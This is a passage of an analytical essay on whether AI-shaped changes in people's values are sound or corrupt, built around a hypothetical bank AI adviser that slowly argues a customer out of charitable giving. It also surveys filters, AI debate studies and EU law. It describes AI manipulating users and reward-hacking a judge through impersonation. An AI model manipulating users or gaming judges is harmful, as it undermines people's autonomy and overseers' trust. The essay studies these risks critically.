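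Suppose Ana's sister shows her how the bank trained the adviser. If Ana feels used and wants to be rid of her new view, the change fails Christman's test. If she replies that an adviser with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and that she has gone over the argument herself, the change passes. This test is better than asking for her approval before or after the change, because it lets her values change and takes account of facts she did not have.

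The test's weakness is that Ana reflects on the history after the adviser has already changed her. Christman anticipates this and rules out reflection under influences that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that gave someone almost no chance to raise questions. Milder influences are harder to classify. The adviser may have spent months teaching Ana to regard guilt about strangers as a symptom of low self-esteem. If so, she will dismiss the pang of guilt she feels when she learns about the bank's training. Anyone applying the test must first decide whether that lesson was an insight or a distortion.

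Christman also takes seriously the objection that people often misread themselves. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue while still married to someone else, and on reflection he convinces himself that he feels only friendly concern. Reflecting on a commitment can also weaken it. A woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her marriage may seriously damage it, even if she has decided to stay. An adviser that asked Ana every week whether she still stood by her giving could weaken her commitment without offering any argument against it.

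However, the test does not require her to keep re-examining her life. According to a review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, people can be autonomous while living by deep commitments they never question, as long as sustained reflection would not alienate them from those commitments.

Ana should apply the same test to her old conviction. Perhaps she began giving as a girl because her grandmother praised her for it, and never thought about it again. If that history bothers her more than the bank's training does, Christman's test favours her new view.

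### Whether other routes lead to the same place

Since Ana's own judgement is in doubt, she could look at what other people conclude. Suppose a hundred people who share her old conviction spend a year examining it separately. Some talk to advisers who argue for it, some talk to advisers who argue against it, and others live in villages that their donations helped. If ninety of them give up the conviction, something other than the peculiarities of Ana's adviser probably changed her mind. She has good reason to reconsider her change of mind if ninety keep it.

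Agreement among a hundred people is reassuring only if they don't share a weakness. If they all have bills to pay, for example, they might all welcome an argument for keeping their money.

A related check is whether the same adviser could just as easily have persuaded Ana to give away half her income. If so, its success proves little. Carlsmith discusses a test of this kind and points out that it would also count against attachments nobody thinks corrupt. People love the town they grew up in, but they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. The test would also miss a corrupting idea that takes hold of people because of its particular content, since no other message would have worked in its place.

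The hundred people could end up with many different views even if no one manipulated them, because their values at the start may not have determined a single answer.

### Which ideal version of Ana?

A common way to define the right answer is through idealised values, the values Ana would hold after reflecting under specified good conditions. On a view Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism, something is valuable relative to Ana if, and because, she would value it after a suitable idealisation. This view is attractive because it means she can be mistaken about values even if no moral facts exist independently of people. For instance, if she cares about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, she is mistaken, because she would stop caring if she knew.

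Carlsmith had tended to favour this view, but he came to think it depends on choices that nothing settles. Removing factual errors like the one about the puppy is comparatively easy. But an idealisation also has to turn a person's conflicting feelings, habits and principles into coherent values, and there are many ways to do that. He looks at three ways of choosing among them.

Giving a person all the relevant information might be a procedure that suits everybody, whatever their attitudes, but a being that could hold so much information would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. This being warily compares the patterns to happiness, admits that they are probably not conscious, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible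 mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became that being, but as he is now, he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Full information may not lead to a single result. If Ana lived among the people she helped and then studied theories of property, she might end up with different values than if she did the two in the opposite order. Full information also would not settle how much weight she should give a strong intuition when it conflicts with a simple and elegant theory.

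Alternatively, Ana's present attitudes could determine the procedure. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about giving. She might also choose badly, such as a procedure that locks in her views on the first morning. And it is odd to let her opinions about reflection overrule all her other opinions when nothing can overrule her opinions about reflection.

Choosing the procedure that Ana would choose if she were already idealised is circular. A skilled brainwasher can convince his victim that the brainwashing showed her the truth, so she would approve of his procedure too. Adding more checks never fully solves the problem, because there is no clear place to stop. If ten copies of Ana should think for a thousand years, it is hard to say why a hundred copies should not think for a billion.

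Carlsmith still thinks people can be mistaken about what to value. Many procedures might lead to similar values, and even those that don't might rule out some of the same ones. He doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him whichever of them is the ideal one. Similarly, if every plausible idealised version of Ana still cared about strangers, she was wrong to stop. Where those versions disagree, Carlsmith would treat them as advisers she may listen to and leave the decision to her.

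One commenter warned that assuming the procedures will agree can do harm. Someone with few settled values risks little by deferring to a process of reflection. But Ana had held her conviction for twenty years, and if the procedures disagreed, she could give up something she cared about deeply because of an arbitrary detail, such as which book she read first.

Shah also worried, in his discussion with Dai, that idealised people who reason in safety and comfort might misjudge experiences they have never had, as Hitchens did. Christiano replied that these people could choose to have those experiences once they were ready, and Shah accepted this. An idealisation therefore need not shelter people, but someone still has to decide when a person is ready and which experiences would improve her judgement.

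### What moral facts would change

We can't reliably judge Ana's change of mind only by whether her new view is true or good, ignoring how she reached it, because nobody can look up the answer. If her sister says the new view is false, she is relying on her own moral judgement, which her own history has shaped. A zealot who used this test would approve of anyone's conversion to his view, however it came about.

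Whether there is an answer at all depends on metaethics. Carlsmith's essay *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a strong form of moral realism, which claims that moral judgements can be true only if there are moral facts beyond the facts about the natural world, and that such facts exist. If that is right, there is a fact about whether Ana owes strangers help, and if two careful versions of her disagree about it, at least one is wrong. Agreement between independent lines of deliberation then means more, because the truth might explain it, much as the temperature explains why several thermometers show the same number. On this view, deliberation is sound if it tends to lead people to the truth, and corruption makes them less likely to reach it.

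Moral realism also raises doubts about the intuitions people start with. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that the evolutionary origins of people's values give them reason to doubt those values. Natural selection favoured ancestors who put their relatives ahead of distant strangers, whether or not that was right. Ana may therefore have found her new view easy to accept for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Even a year of flawless discussion might only have made a biased set of intuitions more consistent.

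If there are no independent moral facts, Ana can still be wrong by her own standards, as she would be about the robot puppy. But two careful versions of her could disagree without either being mistaken, and there may be no fact about whether some changes of mind were corrupt. Carlsmith's problem is then most serious, because the choice of procedure helps determine what is valuable for Ana, and there is no separate truth to compare procedures against. A realist can at least say that the best procedure is the one that leads to the truth, although the realist can't directly check which one that is.

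Realists and their opponents can still agree about many cases, so people can look for some signs of corruption without first settling metaethics. If the adviser gave Ana false information about its own interests, a realist can object that this made her less likely to find the truth, and an anti-realist can object that she now holds a view she would have rejected had she known the adviser's real interests. Both have reason to want her to learn that the information was false, to hear from people who disagree, and to remain free to change her mind back.

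### Signs that do not depend on a full theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that worries people and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Deception, pressure and blocked access to critics are good features to start with, because a reviewer can look for them in a record of Ana's conversations.

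To check for deception, the reviewer would compare the adviser's claims, including any about its own interests, with the facts. The reviewer should also check whether the adviser ever presented Ana with the best case for continuing to give, because a one-sided selection of true claims can also mislead.

Signs of pressure include an adviser turning cold when the person they are advising disagrees, or returning to a subject after being asked to drop it. But making someone feel guilty about a plan that really is cruel may not be manipulation.

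Blocked access to critics is the most worrying of the three, because it removes the people who could have pointed out the other two. The adviser might have told Ana that her sister was only jealous, or that people who defend giving are all hypocrites and not worth reading. There are innocent reasons to keep people apart, as when a friend helps a woman stay away from a violent former partner. But it is hard to think of one for a bank's adviser to keep a customer away from opposing views about charity.

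Ana can also try to explain why she changed her mind. In the account that Jones and Bergen draw on, people who were rationally persuaded understand how and why their beliefs changed, while people who were manipulated can't make sense of their own motives when they look back. If Ana can state the argument in her own words, along with the best objection to it and her answer, that is some evidence that she was persuaded rationally. It isn't proof, because people are good at inventing reasons after the fact, and a fluent adviser would have given her many over a year.

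These signs are more useful for detecting possible corruption than for confirming that deliberation was sound. An honest and patient adviser that encouraged Ana to talk to everyone might still have convinced her with a wrong argument whose flaw none of them could find. If the adviser did deceive her, that wouldn't prove her old conviction right, but it would give her a reason to go through the question again without the adviser's help. In the meantime, she could put a tenth of her income into a separate account and look for the best defenders of the view she gave up. The delay would hurt the people who would have received the money, so it would be better to make such checks during the year of conversations than after it.

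## Tools to protect and improve reasoning

The bank's adviser had a year to influence Ana, and she had no comparable help. An AI of her own might have pointed out that the adviser's arguments all favoured one side, or made the case for giving that the adviser left out. Several groups are designing such tools, but Dai doubted that they could keep up with attempts to manipulate people.

### Why attack may be easier than defence

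Dai's main reason was that an attacker can measure success more easily than a defender. The bank only had to check its customers' balances, while an AI built to protect them would need a measure of how well it told manipulation from honest argument. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden likewise argues that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. He hopes for AI that is much better at persuading people of true claims than of arbitrary ones.

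Dai thought that people with simple values would have a further advantage. Suppose Otto wants as many monuments to his leader as possible and has no doubts about it. Ruth cares about many things and suspects that some of her moral views are wrong. Otto can tell his AI to block every message that might change his values without losing anything he cares about. If Ruth did the same, she would lose the critics she needs. Otto can therefore keep trying to persuade Ruth, but she can't persuade him. Dai added that if their AI systems later made a deal, the terms would probably reflect how much influence each side had by then, so Ruth would do worse there too.

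A perfect filter would remove Otto's advantage, because Ruth could let in every honest argument and nothing else. Christiano was fairly hopeful about filters because he thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker drafts a hundred messages and uses a model of Ruth to pick the most effective, her own AI can use an equally good model to predict what that message will do to her. But a sound argument can also have a large and predictable effect, so her AI would still need to tell whether the message works by manipulation or by sound argument.

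### Filters and guardians

Christiano described how he might live among AI persuaders. He would ignore strangers, and automated systems would read most other messages first and tell him what effect each was meant to have. Senders would put down deposits or accept legal liability, so that a trick would cost them something even if his AI caught it late or only occasionally. He expected the most easily manipulated people to drop out of the contest over the future, though many might return later. He thought the problem, much like computer security, was not especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

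Even an accurate filter blocks many honest messages if manipulation is rare. Suppose Ruth receives 1,000 messages, of which 10 are manipulative. Her filter catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It stops 9 manipulative messages and about 50 honest ones, so only 15% of what it blocks is manipulative. One manipulative message still reaches her. If the filter blocked only 1% of honest messages, about half of the blocked messages would still be honest.

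The filter would probably block some kinds of honest message more often than others. If it has learned from past manipulation, it will be most likely to block messages that are emotional and unfamiliar and that demand large changes in how people live, such as early arguments against slavery. Suppose 20 of the honest messages contain a moral argument that is new to Ruth, and the filter blocks half of them. She would hardly miss the other 40 honest messages it blocks, but she would lose half of the new arguments that might have improved her values.

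Deposits have the same weakness. If every sender deposits £10 per message and loses it when the filter blocks the message, an attacker loses an average of £90 for each message that gets through. Honest senders lose an average of 50p per message, but those with a new moral argument lose £5. The filter could attach a warning instead of blocking, which would let Ruth judge for herself. But if most of the warnings are mistaken, she will learn either to ignore them or to distrust her honest critics.

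Dai asked Christiano how a filter would handle a patient attacker. Suppose Dai told his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some moral theory and started spreading it. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation about ethics. The one way Dai could think of to catch this was for Christiano's AI to model what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and flag messages that departed from it.

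That would create a new problem when Dai honestly changed his mind. His own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would make Christiano's AI more likely to block him, so he might keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend more on what filters predicted people would say than on what people had worked out. Any mistakes the filters' designers had made would also be hard to correct, because anyone who proposed a correction might be an attacker trying to weaken the filter.

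Christiano preferred to judge messages by their effects rather than guess whether the speaker had been compromised. His AI could explain the error in a message that was likely to lead him to a false conclusion, or help him respond to a threat as he thought best. He also argued that an AI can correct for predictable distortion. Suppose Ruth's AI can predict that a certain kind of conversation will raise her confidence in a doctrine by 20 percentage points whether or not the doctrine is true. If she is 70% confident afterward, the AI can act as if she were 50% confident, so the attacker gains nothing.

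This protects the AI's estimate of what Ruth would think on reflection, but Ruth herself is still 70% confident. If the AI acts on 50%, it overrules her. Christiano acknowledged that deferring to a person is different from treating her opinion as evidence, and that nobody has defined the ideal deliberation the AI is supposed to estimate.

An attacker could also draft several remarks that any honest person might make and always send the one that moves Ruth furthest towards the doctrine. Christiano expected her AI to notice after a while that her errors all ran in the same direction. However, the AI never sees the discarded drafts, so it may not be able to tell remarks selected this way from honest remarks that favour the doctrine because the doctrine is right. Christiano thought this problem could arise only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and Ruth and her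 AI don't. This is common in ethics, where people often learn from others whose lives have been different.

Christiano conceded that, for shared moral inquiry, his proposal would look much like the one Dai feared. His plan was to put off most moral deliberation until the most dangerous period had passed. He worried that people would instead go on arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them.

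Other people may want too much protection. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden warns that some will ask their assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, even though those views may be correct, and that communities may press their members to do so. Such a filter would work exactly as its owner wished. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) imagines AI helping people preserve false beliefs indefinitely.

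### Advisers and debates between AIs

A less restrictive defence is to make sure people hear both sides. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and others proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person, or a weaker AI, decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks filter air less well than surgical masks. They did this before and after questioning either one AI adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen answer, or two that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0%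 with one.

In the sessions with a single adviser, the adviser changed the participant's mind 75% of the time when it was right and the participant was wrong, and 51% of the time when it was wrong and the participant was right. Although advisers were more persuasive when they were right, those that disagreed with participants caused 71 mistakes and corrected only 62, because participants had more often been right to begin with.

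Debate mainly protected people who started with the right answer. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with debate. Sceptical participants improved under both arrangements, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with 507 people and a stronger AI. The test used obscure scientific and technological topics, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a short debate. With a single adviser,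 it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Random guessing would have given 50% accuracy, so debate took people from worse than chance to slightly better. Their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Of everyone who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% answered correctly, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance.

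Earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues help explain why results vary. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. One 2026 study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at picking the right answer.

Debate can also make training safer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training an AI to convince an AI judge. Without an opponent, the AI learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was convinced. Adding an opponent made a weak judge more reliable, and letting the first AI reply helped further. In preliminary tests with a stronger judge, the reply made no difference.

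All these experiments used questions with known answers. Nobody can establish that the debaters know better than Ana whether she owes help to strangers, and there is no answer key for checking whether the worse argument won. Debate could still help her by supplying the objections her adviser left out. But debaters built by the same company might share a blind spot, and whoever chose the two positions could exclude a better third one.

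### Mediators, fact notes and fact-checkers

People who reason well separately may do worse together. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments made after a debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Talking it over first did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

In panels of AI judges, discussion pulled the minority towards the majority. When the panel was three copies of the same model, a lone dissenter gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did much better, with judges in the minority giving up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A society that relies on many copies of one adviser could lose this benefit of diversity without noticing.

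An AI mediator tries to help a group agree without letting the loudest members dominate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known example. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a study of more than 5,700 people in Britain. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. The system drafts several joint statements, predicts how the members would rank them, and picks one with broad support. The members criticise it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to converge. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a 2025 talk by the head of Elicit, which makes AI research tools, describes a later project called Decision Mate. Its AI talks to everyone in parallel and passes relevant information between them.

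Mediation is useful to people who have to live together, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since the same propaganda may have misled all of them. When Carro and colleagues required panels of identical AI judges to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A mediator's owner could also bias the outcome by choosing which of several acceptable statements the group sees.

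Crowd-sourced fact-checking on the social network X relies on agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and a note appears publicly only if people across the political spectrum rate it helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts by nearly half. Because notes usually arrive late, they cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about a tenth.

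AI could write notes sooner, and Elicit reports that X's users have already approved an AI-written note. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes to the whole internet. It estimates that checking a post and drafting a note would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Notes would still need approval from readers who disagree with one another, which makes them harder for any one group to control than a verdict from a single company's AI.

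Accurate AI fact-checking may not make people better informed. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT that correctly identified 90% of false headlines. On average, the fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they will still sometimes be unsure, so how they express doubt will still matter.

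Forethought also sketches tools that would help readers judge a source or a way of arguing:

- A reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises, and score how they turned out.
- A provenance tracer would follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence.
- A rhetoric highlighter would underline misleading quotations, buried assumptions and emotionally loaded language. Running it on everything a person reads would use about 3 million tokens, or word fragments, an hour, at a cost of anywhere from $1 to hundreds of dollars.

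These tools might do the most good by changing what people dare to say. A politician who expects voters to see her record of broken promises has a reason to make fewer promises she won't keep. The highlighter, which flags emotionally loaded material, suits moral argument less well than factual argument, because a loaded photograph of a caged animal may also show someone what she has been ignoring.

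### Tools for examining one's own values

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes personal tools that bear more directly on values. One is an AI coach that mostly listens and asks questions, occasionally pushes back, and tries to help people separate what they want from what they think they should want. A "guardian angel" would watch a person's messages and documents and step in when the person was about to act rashly or against their stated values. A recommender would choose articles and videos that users would still be glad to have seen days or weeks later, instead of whatever kept them watching.

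Asking people later is better than counting clicks because it catches ordinary regret. But it doesn't solve the problem that preferences can be influenced, since the woman with the gambling app might still approve of it weeks later. A guardian that enforces stated values has the opposite fault, because it would protect a slave owner's values as readily as Ana's giving.

The tools differ in what they help with and in how easily anyone can check them.

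| Tool | Mainly helps with | How to check it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between AIs | Facts | Use questions with known answers | Both debaters share a blind spot |
| Fact notes and fact-checkers | Facts | Compare them with the evidence | People trust an error or misread doubt |
| Reliability tracker | Facts about speakers | See whether its scores predict later accuracy | Its owner chooses which sources count as true |
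| Mediator | Agreement | Ask the members | The group agrees on a shared mistake |
| Recommender | Facts and values | Ask users weeks later | It changes what users approve of |
| Guardian | Acting on existing values | Look for later regret | It holds people to values they should revise |
| Reflection coach | Values | No agreed test | It steers people while appearing only to ask |

The coach has the most to offer someone like Ana and would be the most dangerous tool in the wrong hands. It would keep what Forethought calls a psychological map of the user, and might read her emotions from video. The designers would encrypt the map and store it on her own device, but a coach trained to serve someone else could exploit the map without leaking it. Forethought calls tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels", and using one might feel the same as using a tool that helps.

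AI can give people some help with values through work they can check, while leaving the final judgement to them. Finnveden suggests that AI could show people the realistic consequences of a moral principle, explain which factual disputes are behind a moral disagreement, and forecast which ways of deliberating will go badly wrong. An assistant could also search Ana's own statements for contradictions, or describe the views of people she disagrees with accurately enough that they would accept the description.

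Finnveden also discusses Tom Davidson's idea of training AI to spot arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Researchers could find such arguments using questions with known answers, then watch for the same patterns in ethics. This is one of the more promising answers to Dai because it gives the defender something to measure. It would catch flattery and false dilemmas, which work on any subject, but would help less against a mistake specific to ethics, such as a wrong view about whether merely possible people matter.

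People also have to use the tools. The students in Beijing mostly ignored free access to foreign news until researchers encouraged them to use it, and Forethought expects that some of those who would gain most from a reflection coach will be too set in their views to try one. Powerful officials and the heads of AI companies may be among them. Researchers at Microsoft point out that when tools challenge their users, too much friction frustrates people, and they ignore it if there is too little.

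### How good tools could do harm

As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools lead to the truth even where nobody can easily check their answers. A tool that clarifies concepts can't build a track record the way a forecasting tool can, and rewarding it for satisfying users may only make it persuasive.

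Relying on such a tool could lead a society to make an irreversible mistake. Forethought's examples include handing the universe to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious and treating conscious digital minds as equipment. A second AI could check the first, but its judgment would need checking too, so this helps only if errors shrink with each round.

People may also become stuck with a poor tool. If millions rely on an early assistant for advice, including advice about which assistants to trust, it can praise itself and disparage its rivals. Its owner might want this in order to manipulate people, but ordinary commercial motives would be enough. Forethought also worries that users will lose the habit of thinking critically, which would make a bad tool harder to detect.

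Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that the effects of tools on reasoning could reinforce themselves. Good tools help people recognise and improve good tools, while bad ones make it harder for people to see what is wrong. In the past, propaganda needed many willing helpers, and people had time to learn how each new medium could deceive them. AI can replace the helpers, and may change the information people receive faster than they can adapt.

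But some tools favour the defender. Forethought points out that faking a claim's origins is difficult, so tracing them should help even after liars adapt. A moral argument's origins have little effect on its strength, though, so tracing would have protected Ana mainly by revealing who trained her adviser.

The proposed remedies rely heavily on outside inspection. Forethought wants tools whose workings others can audit, and suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money concentrate on evaluating tools that richer companies build. One test it describes is to ask an AI the same question twice, swapping which company or ideology a position belongs to. If the answer changes, the AI is biased. The bank's adviser might have failed a version of this test that compared its advice on giving money away with its advice on moving savings to a rival bank. The test would not detect an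 adviser that was wrong about morality but favoured no company or ideology.

### The case for starting early

Finnveden gives several reasons to start building these tools now, even if AI will soon be much better at building them. AI may create hard problems, such as how to treat digital minds, before it becomes good at giving advice about them. An organisation that wants people to trust it in ten years needs to start building a track record now. If public reasoning deteriorates far enough, people may lose the judgement they would need to choose better methods. He thinks this danger is greatest in subjects such as ethics, where there are few objective standards.

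His most original reason is that, on many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side careful AI-based methods will support. People who expect the evidence to support them may agree now to give those methods weight. Once a method's results contradict their views, they will have a reason to call it unreliable. For example, Ruth and a political opponent might both accept a forecasting tool today that one of them would reject after its first unwelcome forecast.

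This argument is persuasive for questions whose answers can eventually be checked against events. It is weaker for moral questions, partly because people can already ask chatbots for their moral views and see whose positions those views support. An early agreement could also commit people to a method that later turns out to be bad, and they would have no failed forecasts from which to detect the problem.

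Early tools may also become entrenched. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway, and that if everyone worried about this holds back, less careful people will build it. But it also worries that people will adopt tools for automated research on concepts and values before anyone has a good way to tell whether they help.

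## Rules, agreements and the pace of deliberation

Reasoning tools help only the people who choose to use them. Laws and agreements could also protect everyone else, by restricting how others may influence people's values or by giving people more time to think. But someone has to enforce these rules, and whoever does gains some power over how other people deliberate.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

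Harmful manipulation is one of nine AI practices that the European Union prohibits, and the ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act forbids anyone to market or use AI that uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques are meant to, or do, substantially change someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The person must also make a decision that they would not have made otherwise, and it must cause someone "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to.

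According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, all these conditions must hold at once, and there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are supposed to draw on them.

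The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines cover systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when it learned to single out gullible users. A provider can escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and it took suitable precautions. Telling the truth is not a complete defence, because the guidelines take consumer law as a model, and the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can mislead consumers if a seller presents it in a distorted way.

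National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check product safety, enforce the ban. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone affected. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

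So far the threat of enforcement has mattered more than enforcement itself. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited AI practice. Responsibility for enforcement is divided among many national bodies. Finding out how a bank trained its AI adviser would also take specialists. Even the EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

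### Which changes in values the ban covers

Slow changes in values could in principle fall under the EU AI Act. The guidelines mention subliminal influence on how people form values and opinions, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* warns that this criterion seems highly subjective and may be difficult to apply. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the law's preamble, includes harms that build up over time. Lasting or irreversible harm usually counts as significant.

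But the main harms that the guidelines recognise are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and these don't include a change in what a person cares about. The table below applies the guidelines to four cases. No authority has ruled on any of them.

| Case | Technique | Harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app exploits a woman's weakness for gambling | Manipulative | She loses her savings | Banned |
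| A companion makes a lonely man dependent on it, and he becomes suicidal | Manipulative | Psychological, perhaps physical | Banned |
| A bank's adviser misleads Ana into giving up charity | Deceptive | Ana has more money; strangers have less | Probably allowed |
| A tutor shows children only their parents' ideology | One-sided, but the parents chose it | Hard to prove | Probably allowed |

Ana might still have a case, because the law also counts harm to other people. A lawyer could argue that the adviser harmed the families who would have received her money. The argument would be stronger if the adviser had talked a million customers out of giving, since the scale of harm also matters. Consumer law might be easier to use, because it doesn't require significant harm. But it protects the decisions people make as customers, so it would help Ana only if the bank had misled her about something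 like her savings.

A separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation gives children extra protection. The guidelines acknowledge that AI designed to keep children hooked could shape their values, but the significant harms they then describe are physical and psychological. Loneliness alone does not qualify someone for this extra protection, though an AI that exploits it may still break the general ban on manipulation.

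The Commission even allows covert influence where it expects the outcome to be good. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that subliminally made people more generous might be legal. The law protects people from harmful results much more than it protects the way they form their values.

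A lower threshold for harm would cover more cases of corruption, but officials would have to decide which changes in values are harmful, and a government could use that power against religions or political movements it disliked. Under the present rules, persuasion is lawful if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Campaigners and preachers who use AI would lose most if officials had more discretion. The EU can add specific prohibitions without giving officials that discretion. Its newest prohibition, which covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

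### What developers ask of their own models

Some AI companies ask more of their models than the law requires. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". An adviser that gradually took over Ana's moral judgement would fall short of this value even if she suffered no harm that a court would recognise.

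However, the value OpenAI calls the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and Ana's bank has intentions too. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's model may direct the model within OpenAI's limits, and the customer may direct it within the limits set by both. If the bank tells the adviser to encourage saving, the adviser has to work out when encouragement begins to undermine Ana's agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. He also finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

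Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to addressing the concern about slow change. Anthropic asks Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and to treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The bank's hidden aim would fail that test. Anthropic also wants users to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. This is a reasonable standard for someone whose judgement is intact, but after a year with the adviser, Ana might endorse her reliance on it because of what it had taught her.

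Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for harmful manipulation that addresses large-scale misuse. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Testing for this might catch a model capable of mass propaganda before it is released. But an assistant that slowly narrowed what its users cared about could stay below the threshold, especially if nobody was misusing it.

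The companies enforce these documents on themselves, mainly through training, and can rewrite them at any time. A careful company also loses business if customers prefer a rival whose model flatters them more. The documents don't bind anyone who retrains an openly available model to persuade. Researchers have already done this with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

### Agreements not to manipulate or race

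Laws about AI products do not stop people from manipulating one another. Christiano suggested that rivals could agree to avoid some kinds of manipulation and to stop racing to make themselves smarter. A whole society could adopt such norms, or divide into communities that each have their own agreement. He thought people might want to do this fairly early if they began to suspect that someone was manipulating the social contract to gain power.

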